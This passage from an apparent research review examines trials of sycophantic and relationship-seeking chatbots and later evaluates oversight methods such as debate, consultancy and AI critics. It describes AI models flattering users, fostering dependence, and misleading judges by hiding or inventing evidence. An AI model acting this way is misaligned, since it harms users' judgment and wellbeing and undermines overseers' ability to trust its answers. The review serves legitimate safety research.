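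Attig and colleagues used these data to check the consistency and structure of two questionnaires, one about how cooperative a partner is and one about the sense of being a team. They published the comparison of the four chatbots separately. Their own evidence that the questionnaires can distinguish good partners from bad comes from 94 students who played Hanabi, a cooperative card game. On a six-point scale of cooperativeness, the students gave human partners an average of 4.1, a program based on human strategies 3.7, and a self-taught program 2.4. The students learned whether each partner was human before they filled in the questionnaire, which could partly explain the small advantage for humans but not the large gap between the two programs.

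The questionnaire was less successful at separating cooperativeness from other favorable opinions of a system. As Attig and colleagues had expected, its scores correlated less with warmth (0.57 on average) and usefulness (0.53) than with competence (0.74), but even the weaker correlations were strong. People who like a system may rate it highly on everything, a possibility that researchers studying flattery need to rule out.

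A sycophancy trial could adapt the known-groups method by first testing its outcome measures on an assistant that is pleasant but advises people badly. Before the trial, researchers could choose an imagined conflict in which outside readers agree who was at fault, and ask people to discuss it with either a flattering or a candid assistant. If the flattering assistant scores higher on a questionnaire about being well advised, the questionnaire is measuring approval and can't serve as the primary outcome. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, ratings of quality and trust would have failed this test, while willingness to repair the conflict would have passed.

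Researchers would still need to check stated willingness to repair against what people later do. They would have to follow up at least some participants from both arms, ideally asking the other person in the quarrel as well, to see whether the arm with higher stated willingness also apologizes more. Finding that the more willing people within each arm apologize more often wouldn't be enough, because a candid assistant might teach everyone to give the answer that sounds mature. That could raise stated willingness by half a point without producing any more apologies, and the pattern within each arm would remain.

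## Do results from one conversation hold over weeks?

A trial with one conversation per person can't show what happens to people who keep using an assistant, even if researchers contact them again months later. With repeated use, the difference between two arms can shrink or reverse. For example, a candid assistant could do worse than a flattering one on the first day but better a month later. Flattery that pleases people at first may bore them by the tenth conversation, or they may learn to discount praise from an assistant that praises everything. They may also form a habit of talking things through with a chatbot and keep it up after they stop enjoying it.

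### What one conversation leaves behind

Some effects of a single conversation fade too soon to matter. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and questioned them again two to three weeks later. In eight of the nine arms, people discussed their health, career or relationships. The prompts in these arms varied independently in whether they stressed safety, asked for actionable advice, and included personal information about the participant. In the ninth arm, people chatted about their hobbies.

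Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than people who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Researchers who measured well-being only on the first day would have concluded that asking an AI for advice makes people feel worse than chatting does, and would have missed that the difference nearly disappeared within three weeks.

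The advice itself had a longer-lasting effect. At follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice arms said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% in the hobby arm. The two groups received different kinds of advice, such as a suggestion to confront a colleague and a tip about gardening, so this gap doesn't measure how persuasive the model was. Comparing advice given with and without the personal information is cleaner because the topics were the same. The personal information raised the share who said they followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

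People who followed the advice also improved more in well-being, but this was just as true of those who followed tips about their hobbies. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better for other reasons. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery, although they found no such link with an overall sycophancy score. Flattery wasn't randomly assigned, so this only hints that a sycophancy protocol might change what people do.

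### A dial for friendliness

To study repeated use, researchers need a difference between study arms that stays the same for weeks, even if participants try to talk the model out of it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, used a method that changes the model's internal activity instead of its instructions.

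A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add at one layer while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

Here $h$ is the model's normal activity, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves as usual. A positive dose pushes it towards some behaviour, and a negative dose pushes it away.

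The behaviour here was relationship-seeking, which includes joking, expressing emotion, claiming lived experience and confiding in the user. Kirk and colleagues generated about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They used nearly all of the pairs to fit $v$ so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They applied $v$ to a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters.

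Writing a system prompt is simpler than steering a model, but users can undo its effect more easily. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. However, that test used steering doses of ±1.5, while the trial used doses no stronger than ±1, so real participants may have had more influence over their assistant than the test suggests.

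A calibration study then had 297 participants rate and rank conversations at steering doses from −1.5 to 1.5. Their ratings of qualities such as warmth and sociability rose almost linearly with the dose, while ratings of coherence showed no significant trend. Without this check, if participants in the main trial disliked a strongly steered model, it would be harder to tell whether they found it too friendly or incoherent.

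In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up and 1,996 began conversations. The researchers randomly assigned about 400 people to each of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the assistant had a memory of earlier chats. Participants talked to the assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session and, about a month later, answered further questions.

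### The appeal fades

After each conversation, participants rated the assistant from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking models (the two positive doses) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (the two negative doses). By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking models and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the rise. If both trends had continued, the gap would have closed after about 32 sessions, but the trial ended before then.

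Helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.22 points on average between the two groups, and that difference stayed stable over the month. People had tired of the friendliness without changing their minds about how useful the model was. Training data usually consist of preferences from early use, and a developer who collected them after one conversation would have overestimated the friendly model's later advantage in engagement almost threefold.

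Other trials have found that some feelings about an assistant become more positive with use. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people seek relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's assistant kept no information between sessions, another's received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third's received a profile based on a long survey. In all three groups, people felt closer to the assistant (by 0.15 points) and rated it more useful (by 0.14) with each session. Personalization made no significant difference to either rating.

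*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Participants in both the sycophantic and neutral arms felt slightly more understood by the AI over time, with a steeper increase in the sycophantic arm. Kirk and colleagues instead found that perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points per week on a 100-point scale, and fell faster with the friendly models.

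Timing can explain part of this conflict. Kirk and colleagues first asked about understanding at the end of the first week, by which point the five-day trial had already ended, so they would have missed an early rise. But timing can't explain the result of the three-week trial, which also differed in other ways. Its conversations were all about personal advice and lasted at least seven turns, while half of Kirk and colleagues' participants debated policy. The models were also different (GPT-4o and Llama). Any of these differences could matter, and finding out which do would require a trial that varies them one at a time.

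### Reliance grows

People can still want an assistant as much as before even when they enjoy it less. Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how sad they were that their conversations had finished. This "separation distress" was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. It rose by an average of 1.9 points per week across all doses, and slightly faster at higher doses.

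Most of that rise came in the last week, when the conversations were about to end for good. The question about sadness meant something different then than it had on the first Friday, when people knew they would be back on Monday. The rise may therefore partly reflect the approaching end of the study rather than a bond that deepened all month. The 6-point difference between the models is more reliable because everyone faced the same ending.

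Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that 23% of people liked the assistant less over the month while their separation distress grew. If both trends were equally likely to go up or down and were independent of each other, a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance. The comparison between arms is more informative. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern.

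After a month with a relationship-seeking model, people also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. In the single-session study, the equivalent difference a month after the conversation was 1.3 points and not significant.

The three-week sycophancy trial had a similar result for advice. Each week, Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assigned AI and from friends and family. People still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. Participants also became slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. This outcome was exploratory but preregistered.

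Over three weeks, sycophancy made no significant difference to the time people spent with others, although one of their single-conversation studies had suggested that people would talk to their friends less. The 592 participants in that study were more likely to feel that they had talked their problem through enough after a sycophantic conversation than after a neutral one (by 0.26 standard deviations).

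Akbulut and colleagues report that after five days of AI advice, people without personalization had become less comfortable asking friends and experts for help. This is weaker evidence because every arm used an AI, and answering questions about one's relationships for a week might make anyone warier of discussing them. In a randomized comparison, participants with the survey-based assistant ended up more comfortable asking experts than those without personalization.

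### What a graded dose adds

A two-arm trial shows whether one version of a model is better than another. A trial with several doses can also show whether a developer has steered the model too far. Suppose average engagement at five doses, from lowest to highest, was 60, 62, 65, 69 and 64, with the unsteered model in the middle. Comparing the unsteered model with the highest dose would show a loss of one point, and comparing the lowest dose with the highest would show a gain of four. Neither comparison would show that engagement peaked halfway between the unsteered model and the highest dose.

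Kirk and colleagues' actual results had this shape. They fitted a curve to all five doses at once,

$$f(\lambda) = b_1\lambda + b_2\lambda^2 + b_3\lambda^3,$$

and found that engagement and attachment both peaked at about 0.5 and were lower at 1. They also had an automatic grader score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28, about halfway between no steering and the dose that people found most engaging.

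A sycophancy trial could use the same design to find out how much candour helps. Perhaps people reconsider a quarrel when an assistant questions their account once, but stop listening when it does so in every reply. Testing more doses makes each comparison less precise. If 2,000 people are split into five arms instead of two, each arm has 400 people instead of 1,000, and the standard error for comparing any two doses is about 58% larger. Fitting one curve to all the doses recovers some of this precision, but only if the true relationship has roughly the assumed shape.

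It is less clear whether a steered Llama can stand in for a model that a developer has trained to be friendlier. It might, because people respond to what a model writes, however it came to write it. Across the doses in the trial, the steered model also stayed within 2% to 5% of its normal scores on most benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. But steering applies the same push to every reply, while a trained model can learn to be warmer when someone is bereaved than when they ask about a train timetable. People may have disliked the highest dose because the warmth came at the wrong moments. If so, a trained model could be much friendlier on average before it put people off, and the peak at 0.5 wouldn't apply to it.

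The vector also affected sycophancy, which rose on benchmarks from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. Some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking could therefore be due to sycophancy. A further trial could test whether a trained model that people rate as equally friendly has the same effects over four weeks.

### Looking for benefits to well-being

None of the trials of general-purpose assistants found a lasting improvement in well-being from the version people liked more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of these trials, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

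| Trial | Exposure | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | One chat, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Personal advice against hobbies | Well-being: −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Kirk and colleagues | Weekday chats for 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking against relationship-avoiding | Emotional health: 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05); social health: 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Kirk and colleagues | Weekday chats for 4 weeks | Personal topics against policy | Emotional health: −0.06 SD (−0.11 to −0.01) |
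| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 chats over 3 weeks | Sycophantic against neutral | No difference in emotional well-being; social satisfaction lower by 0.19 points out of 7 |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text against two voices; three kinds of conversation | No significant effect on loneliness, socializing, dependence or problematic use |

Kirk and colleagues' intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small effects of relationship-seeking. But each of these rows compares one way of using AI with another, so none of them shows whether using AI is better than not using it. Kirk and colleagues state that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit, but this rests on comparing daily users with people who had only one session, and people weren't randomly assigned to these two groups. In that comparison, the daily users who discussed policy had better emotional health, by a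 reported 0.09 standard deviations, though this estimate is oddly close to the lower end of the printed interval, 0.08 to 0.25. Only the daily users who discussed personal matters showed no gain.

Conversation topic probably explains some of the differences between the trials. After a month, personal topics were slightly worse for emotional health than policy, and immediately after a single chat they were worse than hobbies. Fang and colleagues also randomized the topic and found no effect, but with only about 327 people per topic, they would probably have missed an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. They also measured loneliness and dependence rather than depression or anxiety.

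Results may also depend on the product. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial of Flourish, an app designed to support mental health. Over a semester, people with the app gained more in positive emotion than a control group, and their loneliness fell faster. Loneliness also fell in the control group, so without that group, researchers would have credited the app with the whole drop. The result doesn't contradict the comparisons in the table, because Flourish differs from GPT-4o in purpose and design, and its trial addressed a different question.

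The trials also found different effects of personalization. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, it made people more likely to report following advice. In the five-day trial, it made them less willing to accept advice on the first day, by 0.35 standard deviations with the memory-based assistant and 0.41 with the survey-based one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a model seems to know them too soon. But on the first day, the memory-based assistant had no memories to use, only instructions to personalize its replies. Those instructions are a more likely cause, as the paper partly acknowledges. The outcomes also differ, since people in the five-day trial were asked how they felt about the advice straight after hearing it, while those in the other study were asked weeks later whether they had acted on it.

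### Paid use and voluntary use

Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever arm they were in. The researchers randomized the voice and the topic but not the amount of use, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. Lonely people may just talk to a chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study helps, but it can't account for someone who went through a breakup in the second week and then spent every evening chatting.

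A year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, found signs that social chatbot use and loneliness influence each other. Using chatbots more predicted greater loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. Feeling less connected, on a broader measure of social connection, predicted more chatbot use. Because the study was observational, the order of events doesn't establish causation.

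Researchers can avoid this problem by randomizing how much people use an assistant. The deactivation trial described earlier did this by asking one group to stop. To study sycophancy, researchers could randomly assign people to have one, five or twenty conversations with the same model. Assigning people this way would also have made Kirk and colleagues' comparison between single and repeated sessions fair.

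Most of the long trials instead fix the amount of use by paying for it. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks, and Ibrahim and colleagues paid a $10 bonus for finishing all 12 sessions. Let $Y(a,u)$ be how a person fares after $u$ conversations with assistant $a$, where 1 is the candid assistant and 0 is the old one. A paid trial estimates the first of these quantities, while a release produces the second:

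$$E[Y(1,u) - Y(0,u)], \qquad E[Y(1,U_1) - Y(0,U_0)],$$

where $U_1$ and $U_0$ are the numbers of conversations the person would choose to have with each assistant.

Suppose each conversation with the candid assistant raises willingness to repair a quarrel by 0.05 points, and each conversation with the old one raises it by 0.02. If participants are paid to have 12 conversations, the candid assistant comes out 0.36 points ahead. But if they choose how often to talk, and have 12 conversations with the old assistant and only four with the candid one, the candid assistant comes out 0.04 points behind. People may realistically use the candid assistant less. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

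Payment also hides this problem in the dropout figures. Only 9.75% of people who began the five-day trial left early, and about 5% of those in the study by Luettgau and colleagues missed the follow-up. These low rates help keep the arms comparable, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone would have used the assistant without being paid. Researchers could test this by letting participants keep using the assistant without pay for a month after the trial and recording who does.

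### Self-reports and ageing models

Over several weeks, what people report can differ from what they do. In *Bloom* (2025), a four-week study of an exercise coach built on a language model, people with the coach improved more than the control group on several survey measures of mindset. But daily steps, measured by wearable devices, rose by 1,680 on average across both groups, and the increase was 692 steps smaller with the coach, a difference well within the range of chance. Akbulut and colleagues found, by contrast, that people with a memory-based assistant didn't report confiding in it more, even though the number of personal details in their messages rose faster than in the arm without personalization.

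Kirk and colleagues also tried to measure attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their assistant, and 44% said goodbye. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups didn't differ significantly on this measure, although they had differed clearly on reported distress. Saying goodbye may just be politeness, but the result is a reason to treat the questionnaire differences with some caution.

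The results of long trials also tend to be about models that people no longer use. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments from January to April 2026 on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer making decisions about a new model has to judge whether the old results still apply to it.

A quick first check is to repeat only the first session with the new model. If the gap between the candid and flattering versions is much larger or smaller than it was on the first day of the old trial, the later results probably won't hold for the new model either. A matching gap is weaker evidence that they will hold, because a first session can't show how quickly people will tire of one version or come to like the other. If a developer applies the same protocol to successive releases, researchers could keep one trial running across them, with each person staying in the same arm and both arms receiving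 each new model at the same time. This would estimate the effect of using the protocol over time while the underlying model changes, as it does for ordinary users.

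## How is an oversight procedure tested when people cannot check the answers?

Training against sycophancy depends on someone recognizing a sycophantic reply. A rater who has read only one sister's account of a quarrel can't tell whether a reply that takes her side is flattery or a fair verdict. Raters have the same trouble with a long program or a summary of research they don't know, and Wen and colleagues showed that training on such raters' approval can make wrong answers more convincing. Oversight procedures are meant to help these raters. To test one, researchers need participants who can't check the answers themselves, but the researchers must have the right answers to score the participants' judgments.

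### Sandwiching

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to get both. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than non-experts but less than experts, which is why the design is called sandwiching. The non-experts use the oversight procedure to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure of success as the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve when they supervise the same model. For the quarrel, researchers could collect both sisters' accounts, show raters only one, and score the raters' judgments against the verdict of family mediators who had read both.

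Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using an answer key in place of the experts. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of specialized exam questions, and QuALITY, which has questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question. They followed a minimal oversight procedure, chatting with the model however they liked and then choosing an answer.

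| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Chatting with the model closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. The participants' scores on each task are averages over just four people. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each task but excluded one from each who did better alone than the model. They had a reason to do this, since the design requires non-experts who know less than the model, but excluding them also removed the cases where the model was least likely to help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which real supervisors wouldn't.

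### Debate and consultancy

Bowman and colleagues' participants had to find their own ways of catching the model's mistakes. In a debate, a second model takes over much of the search for mistakes. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, and each debater defends one of them. The debaters write their opening arguments without seeing each other's, then respond to each other for several rounds, and the judge decides which answer is right. Supporters of debate hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

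Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used skilled people as stand-ins for future AI debaters. Most of their 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. The debaters and consultants had read a science-fiction story, while the judges saw only their arguments and short quotations that the website marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies ($p = 0.04$). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, the judge believed it 40% of the time.

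The researchers added consultancy about four months after data collection began, so sessions were not randomly assigned to debate or consultancy. Judges may have had more practice by then, which would favour consultancy, but the pool of debaters had also changed.

In the same study, GPT-4 did no better as a debater than as a consultant. It kept repeating quotations and seldom answered its opponent's points. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better debates from GPT-4 Turbo by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the one a model rated most persuasive. They gave debate and consultancy the same total word limits. Their 21 judges, selected from 30 for consistency and good explanations, made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

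| Study | Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |

In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy. When judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. When they got a consultancy wrong, it was usually because they had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was hiding it.

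In a debate, unlike in a consultancy, judges hear a case for both answers and each side can rebut the other. Either difference could explain the ten-point gap. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates them with a condition called double consultancy, in which the judge reads arguments for both answers from advisers who never saw each other's arguments. If judges do as well in this condition as in a debate, the rebuttals add nothing and developers could leave them out.

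### Accuracy can rise along with confident errors

Accuracy treats a hesitant mistake and a confident one alike, but a supervisor can ask for a second opinion when in doubt. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and people judge its answers with or without its help:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on the AI's 80 right answers | 60 | 76 |
| Right verdicts on its 20 wrong answers | 10 | 4 |
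| All right verdicts | 70 | 80 |
| Wrong verdicts that people are at least 90% sure of | 3 | 12 |

Help raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. But if an expert rechecks every verdict that people are less than 90% sure of, 12 errors get through with help, compared with three without it. People with help also catch fewer than half as many of the AI's mistakes as people without it.

Researchers therefore also measure calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Well-calibrated judges are right on 80% of the verdicts they are 80% sure of. One common measure is the Brier score,

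$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the judge's confidence in verdict $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a wrong verdict given with 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum.

In Bowman and colleagues' study, the model's help raised people's average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy, and their average calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points. When the researchers combined the four participants' votes, the group was 99% sure of 84 answers, but about 16 of those were wrong. On QuALITY, however, calibration improved with help.

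In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, verdicts were more accurate when judges were more confident. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), which included debates manipulated to exploit judges' biases, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

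In practice, it also matters how long a procedure takes and how often it leads people to abandon a right answer. If a procedure takes twice as long, a supervisor can check only half as many answers. Researchers can measure how often people abandon right answers only if they ask for a verdict both before and after the procedure.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges who already had views on the topic, unlike people judging questions about an unfamiliar story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Participants gave a verdict before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. Each session took about 11 minutes.

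| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 448 | 448 |
| Right before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Right after | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges who went from right to wrong (share of their sessions) | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Brier score | 0.231 | 0.335 |

After consultancy, judges' confidence had a worse Brier score than they would have got by always saying 50%. After debate, their score was only slightly better than that 50% baseline.

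Debate's advantage was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and a non-significant 4.7 points among sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasize the larger benefit for mainstream judges, but their test of whether the benefit differed between the two groups was inconclusive ($p = 0.13$).

The comparison with consultancy also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. From Rahman and colleagues' subgroup figures, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. If the consultant were correct with probability $q$, and judges behaved the same way, their accuracy would be

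$$0.84q + 0.37(1-q).$$

This matches debate's 70% when $q \approx 0.7$. If the adviser were correct 90% of the time, judges would score 79% after consultancy, and people who accepted everything it said would score 90%. Judges would probably trust such an adviser more, so the exact figures would change. But a developer whose model is usually right shouldn't expect debate to improve on the model's overall accuracy just because it beat consultancy in this experiment.

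Debate may still be better at catching the model's mistakes. People who accept every answer catch none, and judges who faced a consultant arguing for the wrong answer were right only 37% of the time. If debates are equally accurate whether or not the model would have answered correctly, judges would catch about 70% of its errors but also reject about 30% of its right answers.

### Critiques of an answer

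A critique is a simpler form of help, in which a model lists possible problems in an answer and a person decides which are real. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI on code written by ChatGPT, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and kept notes on what they had done. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed code without seeing these notes. Some worked alone, and others started with comments from CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults. Reviewers took about 50 minutes per example when writing their own reviews.

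Raters then compared the reviews without knowing who had written them. They had a description of the bug, so they could tell whether a review had found it. CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than people working alone. On bugs that ChatGPT itself had made, people with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people without it, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. People working with CriticGPT removed some of its invented bugs and trivial complaints, though their reviews still contained more of these than reviews by people alone.

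McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it objected, a contractor who read the objection agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a serious problem. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. The 24% came only from answers the critic had objected to, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of reading a critique. The test also had no answer key, so some contractors may have believed in problems that didn't exist.

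McAleese and colleagues assumed that better reviews lead to better models. They didn't test this because collecting separate training data with and without the critic would have been too expensive. They note that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases into the data.

People may also find a critique hard to check, but they might be able to judge a critique of it instead. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports experiments with people and AI that support the idea that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and judging a critique of that critique is easier still.

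### Combining human and AI raters

Even when an AI rater is more accurate than people overall, people can help where it is weakest. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Careful raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of ordinary raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

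The researchers then tested which parts of the AI's work people should see by assigning separate groups of raters to ten conditions. Showing the AI's search results and the evidence it had selected raised individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but made them less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing people a debate, with one argument for each side, did not improve accuracy.

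The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when raters saw evidence from the AI and there were enough of them for a majority vote. Jain and colleagues compared this with the earlier 89.3%, but many raters had practised in between. Practice may explain part of the two-point gain, because the combined system reached 90.3% in a later round with no AI help for the raters. By then, evidence from the AI no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

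Later studies covered more kinds of task and found smaller gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined the judgements of over 420 people with those of GPT-5-mini and scored 0.4 points higher than the AI alone. On questions where the AI was unsure, showing people its two likeliest answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, which was less than one question below the assisted people on a test of 122. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. On questions that the AI got wrong, people's accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

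For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. In one condition, Gemini split each question into parts, answered the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The accuracy of three-person majority votes rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions Gemini got wrong when tested alone, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, and the raters corrected about 200 fewer of its errors. A larger gain on questions Gemini got right hid this loss in the overall figure. The raters also reported higher confidence, much like the people in the invented example.

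Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed to the results. The procedure also didn't work as planned on at least one set of questions, about cultural knowledge, where Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself. People were mostly reviewing its answers, so the result is little evidence of what happens when they do a substantial share of the work.

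A perfect rule for choosing between unaided people and Claude Sonnet would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of data and methods, and even the best rule for each scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

### Would the results hold for stronger models?

These experiments use today's models and people to learn about supervising models that know far more than their supervisors. One objection is that the gap in the debate experiments is artificial, because judges were as intelligent as the debaters and lacked only a story they could have understood if allowed to read it. Hiding the story is useful because it makes judges rely on the debate while ensuring that researchers know the answer. But a future model might reason better than its judges, and its best argument might be one that no judge can follow.

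Khan and colleagues' preliminary tests suggest that this difference matters. When GPT-4 debated before a weaker AI judge on general-knowledge questions, with no hidden text, debate didn't make the judge more accurate. AI judges also did worse without genuine quotations, because the debater with the wrong answer could invent evidence more easily. A supervisor may have nothing comparable to these quotations to rely on when the evidence is a long proof or the model's own knowledge.

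Real supervisors may have more expertise and time than the judges in these studies. This objection applies less to the study by McAleese and colleagues, whose reviewers came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. Researchers also cannot assume that what helps a weak judge will help a strong one more. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the benefit of evidence disappeared as raters improved, so a developer would need to repeat the test with its own supervisors.

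It is also unclear how well the results apply to a model that is trying to mislead people. Consultancy and debate partly address this by assigning models to defend wrong answers, but current models may do so badly. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4, as a consultant, defended a wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it defended a right one. Human consultants were much better at deceiving judges.

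Supporters of debate reply that it should become more useful as models get better at arguing, because a skilled opponent can expose a skilled liar. Michael and colleagues point out that debate's advantage over consultancy was −2 points when GPT-4 did the arguing and +10 when people did. If every session is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this 12-point change is roughly −4 to 28, so it could be due to chance. Khan and colleagues have stronger evidence. Across 20 versions of their debaters, the more persuasive ones led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts.

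But the judge in that comparison was an AI, and AI judges don't reliably behave like people. They were less accurate than people in the study by Khan and colleagues (76% against 88%), but more accurate in the study by Rahman and colleagues when they imitated participants' backgrounds and beliefs (78.5% against 70.1%). Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report another difference in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Researchers can use AI judges to find out which versions of a procedure are worth testing, but they still need to run the final test with people.

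The debate experiments also guarantee that one side is right, because researchers use the hidden answer to decide what each debater defends. Outside the lab, both answers may be wrong, and two copies of one model may make the same mistake. Researchers could make the test harder by including questions where both answers are wrong, letting judges reject both, and recording how often judges confidently choose one anyway.

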